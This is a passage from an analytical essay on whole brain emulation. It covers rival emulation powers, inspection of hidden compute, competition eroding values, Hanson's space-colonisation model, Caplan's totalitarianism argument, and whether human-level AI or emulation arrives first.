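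None of this helps if a violator has computers that the inspectors don't know about. At present, they would be difficult to hide. An emulation that needs 12,500 data-centre chips, at about 700 watts each, draws nearly 9 megawatts, so a secret staff of a hundred would need its own power station. If emulations needed only 16 watts, as in Hanson's example of a fast emulation, a megawatt would run more than 60,000 of them, and a state could hide them in an ordinary factory. Inspections would therefore be easiest to set up in the early years, but the powers would then have the least experience of working together, and some would still expect to win.

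Shulman thinks the powers could extend these methods to many superorganisms and so form a singleton. In his chapter on multipolar outcomes, Bostrom also considers how a singleton could form after the transition. According to a 2020 summary of *Superintelligence*, the powers might unify by treaty, which would let them avoid wars and arms races and use the resources of space. Alternatively, a second technological transition might give one of them a decisive strategic advantage. This possibility makes a treaty harder to negotiate, because a power that expects to make the next breakthrough has little reason to sign. The others have good reason to seek a treaty quickly, but they may not be able to offer that power enough to join.

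### What competition might select away

People might want a singleton even if the powers never fought. Bostrom's 2004 paper *The Future of Human Evolution* argues that unrestrained competition could gradually remove what people value. In one of its scenarios, emulations replace parts of their own minds with standard modules that do the same work more efficiently, until nobody conscious is left. In another, the minds stay conscious but lose interest in anything that isn't economically productive, such as play, humour and art. Bostrom thinks some of these traits may have spread because they signal qualities that are hard to fake, but an employer who can test a mind directly doesn't need the signal.

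Shulman argues that competition might lead teams to accept such changes. If a small gain in productivity decides who gets the hardware, teams would be under great pressure to alter their minds in ways that raise output but risk insanity or a change of values. A cautious team that refused would lose its hardware to teams that took the risk and were lucky.

A government could counteract this pressure with taxes. If minds with a sense of humour produce 5 per cent less than minds without one, a 5 per cent tax on the latter would remove their advantage. But a tax in one country would have the same weakness as a national limit on copying. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution in the long run.

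Hanson accepts much of the prediction but doubts that the remedy is worth adopting. In his 2006 debate with Hughes, he said that only population controls "far more Draconian than those in China today" could prevent low wages and Darwinian selection (China still had its one-child policy then). Such controls would stop the vast majority of possible emulations from existing. He also expected selection to favour minds that value life even when it is hard or short, so their lives might look worse to us than to them.

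This is only partly reassuring. Selection would favour minds that keep working and agree to be copied. Minds that love life would do both, but so would minds that only fear stopping and minds that feel nothing. Strict limits on copying would be a disaster or a rescue depending on which of these minds competition would produce, and nobody has any evidence about that yet.

### Colonists selected for speed

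Competition could also continue in space. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models colonists who spread between "oases", such as stars, by sending out seeds. A seed lands, grows a colony and eventually launches more seeds. Whoever reaches an empty oasis first keeps it. The expected number of a colony's seeds that survive the journey is

G = R(s)/(C·A),

where R(s) is what the colony has to spend on seeds after growing for s years, C is the cost of a seed, and A is the number of seeds that it must launch for one to survive.

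At the leading edge, colonists travel at the highest average speed that keeps G at 1 or above. If G were higher than 1, some of them could launch a little earlier, leave fewer surviving offspring and still pull ahead, and their descendants would become the new leading edge. Hanson finds that, at a stable edge, only one of the seeds a colony launches survives on average.

Suppose a colony starts with one unit of resources, which doubles every ten years, and each seed it launches uses one unit. Each flight covers ten light years in 20 years, and one seed in a thousand survives. A colony that launches after 100 years sends about a thousand seeds and leaves one successor, so its lineage advances ten light years every 120 years. A colony that waits 200 years leaves about a thousand successors, but its lineage takes 220 years to advance the same distance. After 10,000 years, the first lineage is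 833 light years out and the second is only 455 light years out, with the best oases ahead of it already taken.

If a colony spends half its resources on living well, it has to wait one more doubling before it can launch. Each step then takes 130 years instead of 120, so its lineage travels only about 8 per cent more slowly. In Hanson's model, however, even a slightly slower lineage eventually drops out of the leading edge. If the two lineages set out in opposite directions and never met, the slower one would still reach 79 per cent of the volume that the faster one did.

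Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves thick trunks mostly untouched. Colonists who fell behind would probably keep their ancestors' preferences and hurry to catch up instead of building lasting civilisations. This result depends on colonists having varied or changeable values and being free to act on them long enough for selection to determine who leads. It also depends on nobody enforcing property rights in empty oases, and Hanson thinks enforcement would be especially hard when seeds travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. He acknowledges that the model leaves out coordination between colonies, and that slower waves of colonists with quite different preferences might follow.

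*Space races*, a later study of rapid settlement, notes that Hanson's colonists make short journeys, so selection acts over many generations. Crossing a thousand light years in ten-light-year steps takes a hundred generations, but a civilisation that launched long-range seeds directly from home might need only a few. Selection would then have much less chance to change what colonists want, and the intentions of whoever launched the first seeds would matter more.

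Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, writes that the colonists' character will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Shulman thinks emulations would probably try to form a singleton if they could solve the coordination problem before they dispersed. Afterwards it would be too late, because a reply from the nearest star takes about eight and a half years, and a colony there with an 18-month doubling time could grow fiftyfold while the sender waited. Inspectors could travel with every ship, but only if the powers agreed to this before the first one left, since a single ship without inspectors could found a lineage that nobody could catch.

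Dispersal would therefore rule out a singleton formed later, and might be the only thing that could make a multipolar outcome permanent, though that outcome might not be peaceful. Phil Torres argues in Nautilus that colonising space could raise the chance of human annihilation. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, calls this Hobbesian picture of a war of all against all largely flawed. Distance weakens deterrence, because retaliation could take decades, but it also makes conquest less worthwhile, because there is little benefit in taking a colony too far away to govern.

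### What a world without rivals would lose

Caplan makes the main case against a singleton in "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic. He argues that the Soviet and Chinese regimes were very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, so he doesn't think totalitarian governments fell because their systems didn't work. In his view, the two regimes softened because later leaders, such as Khrushchev and Deng, were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Senior officials had seen that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime that shut out the rest of the world could no longer borrow its ideas and would eventually fall far behind its rivals.

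A totalitarian world government would not face this choice. Its officials would have no better-run country to compare it with, and it could let science and the economy stagnate without risking invasion. Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that such a government will arise within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He lowers the chance to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raises it to 25 per cent if the number falls to one. He more or less admits that these figures are guesses based on a few twentieth-century regimes, but his explanation of why rivals matter doesn't depend on them.

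Emulation would make the problem worse because it could free dictatorships from the problem of succession, which Caplan thinks is their most important weakness. He worries about life extension for dictators and brain scans that expose hidden sceptics. An emulated ruler wouldn't age, and a government could test copies of every candidate for high office. Shulman himself says a police force of identical copies could enforce either a liberal democratic constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

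Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than today's arrangements do. Caplan answered that any world government would start out democratic, and that the danger was that it might later become totalitarian. This is a serious objection to Shulman's scheme, which would put inspectors with matching values in every country before anyone knew who would control them a century later.

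Having several powers doesn't always protect people either. Caplan points to the three totalitarian states in George Orwell's *1984*, whose officials have no better society to compare their own with. If every emulation power ruled through obedient copies, their rivalry would keep any one of them from winning, but nobody would have a freer country to move to. Caplan thinks secession would be the greatest danger to such a world, because each new state might liberalise and make the others look bad. If he is right, making it easy for new powers to form would protect freedom as well as the balance of power.

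The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet". Emulations could leave a country over a data connection, but only if whoever held their files allowed it and someone abroad had the hardware to run them.

Rivals can also correct mistakes, since countries with different policies can see which ones work. How much this helps depends on how far the harm from a mistake spreads. Suppose any government has a 10 per cent chance of adopting a disastrous policy. Under a singleton, everyone faces that risk. With ten independent powers, a local disaster, such as a bad law on pensions, would ruin one of them on average, and the other nine could learn from it. But if any one power's mistake could ruin the whole world, as an escaped weapon might, ten powers would raise the risk to 65 per cent. Shulman's risky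 alterations to minds could begin as local mistakes and spread, because other teams would copy an alteration that raised output before anyone discovered what it did to people's values.

Hanson's objection in *Shulman On Superorgs*, that shared values are hard to maintain in large groups, also counts against a worldwide union. The inspection scheme avoids some of this difficulty because members have to agree only on what the treaty forbids. But they would have to keep agreeing as their economies and populations changed.

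### Breaking up whoever grows too large

A third arrangement would deliberately keep power divided. Competition law already does this to companies, and a similar law could forbid any team or state to own more than, say, 30 per cent of the world's hardware. A state could enforce such a law on the teams within its borders because it is stronger than any of them, but no authority is strong enough to enforce it on states.

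If the powers created an agency strong enough to break up the largest of them, it could defeat any challenge and decide who owned the world's computers. The agency would come very close to being a singleton under Bostrom's definition, even if it only ever prevented monopolies. The powers would also have to trust it not to use its strength for anything else, which brings back Caplan's objection.

The other powers could instead enforce the limit themselves. When one of them reached 30 per cent, the rest would have 70 per cent between them and could probably force it to stop. They would have to act quickly, because if the violator kept growing while the others stood still, it would match their combined size after about 1.2 doublings. That would take 22 months at an 18-month doubling time but only about five weeks at a monthly one, and governments have taken longer than five weeks to agree on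 much smaller matters.

A compromise would be for the powers to share inspectors but not weapons. Joint teams would look everywhere for hidden machines and forbidden experiments, while each power kept enough force to destroy the inspectorate's computers if the inspectorate began to give orders. The inspectorate would then not be a singleton, because it could not guarantee its own survival. But a power could also destroy the inspectorate to hide a violation, and the others would have to decide very quickly whether it had done that or acted in self-defence.

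## What changes if artificial intelligence comes first, or soon after?

The arguments about rival emulation teams mostly leave out competitors that aren't emulations. When readers objected to *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson answered that the post assumed emulation "without other forms of machine intelligence", and that other scenarios would need separate posts. That assumption was a sensible way to keep the question manageable in 2008, but it is much harder to accept now, because human-level artificial intelligence (AI) may well arrive decades before anybody emulates a human brain.

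### Which is likely to come first

In Sandberg's 2014 forecasting model, the median date for human emulation was 2064. Schons gives an earlier date, the late 2040s, but it depends on success with animals. He thinks a convincing model of a fruit fly or a young zebrafish could come within three to eight years if somebody spends about $100 million. A mouse might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, or ten years later for about $10 billion.

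Even then, the first human model might be of little use to a team. Schons expects researchers to combine data from many brains, so the model wouldn't have any particular person's memories. A law firm couldn't use it to copy its best lawyer. The model might also be unable to learn. Most models so far keep the strengths of their connections fixed, and according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, such a model would behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. Schons lists learning among the things an emulation must include, but the slow chemical changes behind it are among the hardest to measure.

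Forecasters expect AI much sooner. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, now expects human-level AI in 2028 or 2029. He has a company to promote, and has said that some of his urgency is meant to make governments pay attention. The LessWrong author expects human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten.

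Suppose that human-level AI has the same chance of arriving in every year from 2026. If that chance is 10 per cent a year, there is about a 10 per cent chance that AI won't have arrived by 2048, Schons's central date for emulation. If it is 3 per cent a year, there is a 51 per cent chance. If emulation arrives 20 years later, these chances fall to 1 and 28 per cent. So even somebody very sceptical about AI should give emulation only about an even chance of coming first, and only if Schons's date holds.

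### How far AI could shorten the wait

AI would also speed up work on emulation, so emulation might follow soon after AI. The LessWrong author thinks the gap would still be about a year or more, because AI can't do much to hurry chemistry and biology.

Researchers would first need the rules by which neurons change with experience. They could find these rules by growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them, preserving them, and reading out their molecular state. The neurons take one to three months to mature, and reading one out destroys it, so each gives a single measurement. A million measurements might cost $100 million, and a hundred million measurements might cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many are needed. Researchers could instead simulate the molecules inside a synapse. This currently costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement, but AI might make it far cheaper.

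The project would then have to test its methods on at least one mouse. The author considers a two-month cycle of building and testing optimistic. For the human brain, technicians would cut the tissue into about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre, and each block would need four or five days of chemical treatment and imaging. More microscopes would shorten the scan, but preparation would still take several weeks.

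Most of these steps have to happen in order. The author thinks the project could finish in six months if everything worked the first time and it spent about $10 billion on equipment, but that more than twelve months is more likely. The one-year gap is therefore a judgement about how often things would go wrong. Schons also doubts that gains from AI would multiply across dozens of steps that depend on one another.

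The author guesses that everything the field does before AI arrives would shorten the remaining work by only half a month to three months, since AI would redo most of it better. A project that had led its rivals by five years might then be only a few weeks ahead.

### Could money or better methods change the order?

Emulation research is so small that a large budget might transform it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that no more than about 5,000 people do relevant work, even counting those in overlapping fields, and the LessWrong author estimates dedicated funding at the low tens of millions of dollars a year. The author accepts that emulation would arrive sooner if it were funded on the scale of AI research, but doubts anybody will spend that much before AI arrives.

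Methods have improved quickly even without such a budget. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain could take 17 years, and that paying people to correct the software's mistakes could cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks the mapping could take about five years and $100 million, largely because new software corrects most of the mistakes itself. Mapping a human brain would still be expensive. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would come to $86 billion for a human brain.

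AI has helped improve brain mapping, and Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect it to drive much of further progress in mapping and simulating brains. This makes it harder for emulation to overtake AI, because emulation research would speed up most when AI was already close.

Emulation is more likely to come first if AI stalls. *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (Koene, 2024) starts from the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that it is "this decade or bust" for human-level AI. Developers are increasing their computing power faster than they can sustain for long. If they haven't built human-level AI by the time that growth slows, it could take much longer, and emulation would have time to catch up. A crash programme might also speed up emulation. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue in which Sandberg took part, examines one such proposal, which its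 organiser calls "huge if true".

### If emulations come first

Emulations would probably not be the last form of machine intelligence. Bostrom argues that a society of emulations might go on to build AI that isn't based on any particular brain, which he calls a second transition. *Superintelligence 27* gives his reasons why this might be safer than building AI without emulations first. The change would be less abrupt, because the minds already in charge would be numerous and fast. An AI that thinks a thousand times as fast as a human is only ten times as fast as an emulation running at a hundred times human speed. Bostrom also thinks an AI is easier to control when its controllers are closer to it in ability. If the emulations were cleverer than people, they might also solve more of the technical problems before building the AI.

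But if emulations came first, the world would have to survive two dangerous periods instead of one. If, for example, building AI directly carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe and the arrival of emulations carries 8 per cent, developing emulations first is safer only when it reduces the later risk from AI to below 13 per cent. The 80,000 Hours profile *Whole brain emulation* makes the same general point, and adds that emulations might be less intelligent than other forms of AI, so people would still have a reason to build those. Bostrom thinks emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, but finds the overall effect unclear when the second is included.

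Bostrom also expects emulations to extend the lead of whoever develops them first, and thinks that team might then be able to build AI with little disturbance from rivals. This would help safety, since a team with no close rivals has time to take precautions. It would also let one team win both races. Rivals who would accept being second in emulation because they expected to catch up would have much more to fear if the leader's AI might make catching up impossible.

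A lead in emulation would become a lead in AI only if a shortage of researchers were holding back AI development. An AI company that already had good methods and more chips could finish before the team with emulations. If several teams had emulations, they would start the race to AI together, each with staff who could work around the clock, and they would again be under pressure to skimp on precautions.

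### A million emulated researchers

Shulman thought superhuman AI could follow emulations within weeks. In the comments on *Emulations Go Foom*, he asked Hanson to imagine fitting a hundred years of studying the relevant work into eight hours, then splitting into a million copies that ran a thousand times as fast as a person. He asked whether these copies would really fail to build a superhuman AI within a month. He then asked the same about a million copies of a mathematician as good as John von Neumann, then a billion and a trillion, all with working emulations to experiment on.

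Hanson wrote that, from his own experience in AI, he expected the problems left after the easy gains to be "very hard to crack", though he allowed that such a rich society might solve them. In his next comment in the published exchange, he left other kinds of machine intelligence for later posts.

In Shulman's scenario, a million copies running at a thousand times human speed would do about 83 million years of work in a month. It is hard to believe this would achieve nothing, even if much of the work had to wait for experiments. But the estimate depends entirely on hardware. If one emulation needs 20,000 data-centre chips, the central estimate in the LessWrong post, a million running at human speed would need 20 billion, about 500 times the post's projection for the world's AI chips at the end of 2026. Those projected chips could run about 2,000 emulations. Even at five times human speed,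 these would do only 10,000 years of research a year and would need more than 8,000 years to match one month in Shulman's scenario. They would also leave no chips for training an AI.

Shulman's argument is therefore strong if emulation arrives long after the hardware is cheap, but weak if emulations first run on machines like today's. Human researchers have meanwhile taken AI a long way since 2008 without help from emulations. This counts against Hanson's view that the problems are so hard, but it also makes emulated researchers less likely to be the ones who solve them.

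### If AI comes first

The LessWrong post uses a forecast of chip production to estimate how many emulations the world could run at human speed. The forecast gives the equivalent of 40 million H100 chips at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027. The table uses the 2026 figure and varies the number of chips each emulation needs.

| Chips per emulation | Emulations on all the world's AI chips | Emulations on 1 per cent of them |
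|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 20,000 (central estimate) | 2,000 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 40,000 | 400 |
| 15 | 2.7 million | 27,000 |

A team with 1 per cent of the world's AI chips could run about twenty emulations. They could do useful work, but they couldn't staff an army or supply the labour for a whole profession.

Because memory is the tighter limit, the most important gains come from shrinking the stored brain. Leaving out weak synapses might cut memory by a factor of two to ten, but the central estimate already assumes a moderate saving of this kind. Going much further would require training a smaller network to imitate the emulation. The last row of the table shows how far this might go, using a 2020 estimate by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith of the computation needed to match what a brain does. Fifteen chips could supply that much computation, but they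 hold only 1,200 gigabytes in total, so the brain's stored state would also have to shrink more than a thousandfold. The author thinks a small network might imitate a person's next few seconds quite well, but is much less confident that it would follow how that person's beliefs change over months.

Competition from AI weakens the position of emulations. Current AI models need about 8 to 16 chips per running copy, so the chips for one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a model. If those copies could do the same job, each would cost about $24 an hour at $2 per chip-hour, against $40,000 for the emulation. In a market where a template can lose its hardware over a 2 per cent disadvantage, an emulation could not compete. It would need to become about 1,700 times as efficient to break even, and AI would be improving in the meantime. Larger models would narrow the gap, but even at 100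 chips per copy, the chips for one emulation could run 200 copies.

Whoever controlled the best AI could decide whether emulation teams existed. They would have the software that speeds up the research, and probably a large share of the chips. They could finish an emulation about a year later, or keep the software and chips from anyone else who wanted to build one. If several companies or states had comparable AI, each could sponsor an emulation team, but the balance of power between them would depend on their AI, not their emulations.

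Emulations would still be useful for work that requires a particular person. A ruler who wants to outlive his body needs only one emulation, so a shortage of chips wouldn't prevent Caplan's undying dictator. But he would be taking a serious risk, because small chemical changes in the brain alter how people learn and feel. The LessWrong author compares an emulation whose learning rules are slightly wrong to a person after long-term drug use, and thinks early emulations might well be "effectively drunk or insane".

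Competition between emulation teams would matter much more if the world stopped developing AI before AI became too powerful, but still allowed emulation. The LessWrong author gives only a 1 per cent chance that governments agree on such a halt and that emulations are useful during it. The halt would also have to last the year needed to build an emulation. If it had a one in twelve chance of collapsing each month, it would have a 35 per cent chance of lasting that long. Inspectors who monitored large groups of chips to enforce a ban on AI would also find any emulation team, since the team would need the same chips. The authority that ran the inspections could choose who was allowed to have emulations.

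### A winner from outside the race

An AI company could also benefit from emulation research long before anyone completes an emulation. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on LessWrong, argues that any project that makes real progress will produce partial brain emulations on the way. An accurate model of how a single neuron changes over several weeks would count as one. Some features of the brain are much easier to record and model than others, so researchers will have working models of the easy ones before they can model the rest. If the easy ones include methods that make people intelligent, AI developers can use them at once.

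Suppose a complete emulation requires ten discoveries, researchers publish one every two years, and the first four are enough to improve AI greatly. AI companies would then have what they need after eight years, and emulation projects after twenty. The AI company with the most chips would win, even if the emulation projects had been running a close race with one another.

The post's author also expects projects to fill gaps in their knowledge with machine learning, training the missing parts until the whole model performs well. It is easier to train a part to be useful than to make it work as the human original does. The result might resemble a person for 30 seconds and then drift into something else, making it a poor emulation but possibly a good AI. A project could try to prevent leaks by working entirely in secret, but the author doubts it could keep such a long and varied programme secret.

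Emulation researchers openly say their work could be used in AI. The Allen Institute lists as one benefit of emulation brain-based AI systems that are more accurate and use less energy. Schons describes brain models as a way to study nature's solutions to computing problems "so that we might deploy them elsewhere". The Stanford plan to model the human brain doesn't require a complete emulation first, though The Transmitter questions whether the model is feasible or useful.

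One reply is that neuroscience has contributed little to AI so far. An appendix to the 2026 LessWrong analysis, written mostly by Claude, lists major advances in machine learning and finds a strong influence from neuroscience in only two, the original idea of a neural network and the convolutional networks used for images. Its central guess is that neuroscience accounts for 3 per cent of AI progress, so even if emulation projects did all of the relevant neuroscience, they would bring AI forward by only about 11 days a year. Past averages would be misleading, though, if AI developers were stuck on a problem that the brain had solved. The analysis allows for this by assuming a 20 per cent chance per decade of a discovery that saves five years, which it calls generous. On that assumption, neuroscience would account for about 10 per cent of AI progress.

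Another reply is that mapping a brain's connections is much less risky than working out how its neurons learn. Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, hopes that nobody reverse-engineers the cortex soon, but supports better mapping. According to a review of the post, his reason is that wiring maps reveal more about the brain's system of reward and motivation than about how it learns. They might therefore do more to help people give AI good aims than to help make it capable. IFP's *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* makes a similar case, and notes that existing maps leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. A commenter on the LessWrong post about partial emulations agrees that whole-brain mapping would do more good than harm, and would judge each project by what people could learn from it. The post's author partly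 accepts the point about mapping.

If Byrnes is right, the order in which a project does its work strongly affects who benefits. A project that starts by modeling how neurons learn gives AI developers something useful early. One that starts by building a scanning factory gives them very little for years, but its scans can't become emulations until somebody works out the learning rules. An AI company that found those rules first would already have the chips and would need only a copy of the scans.
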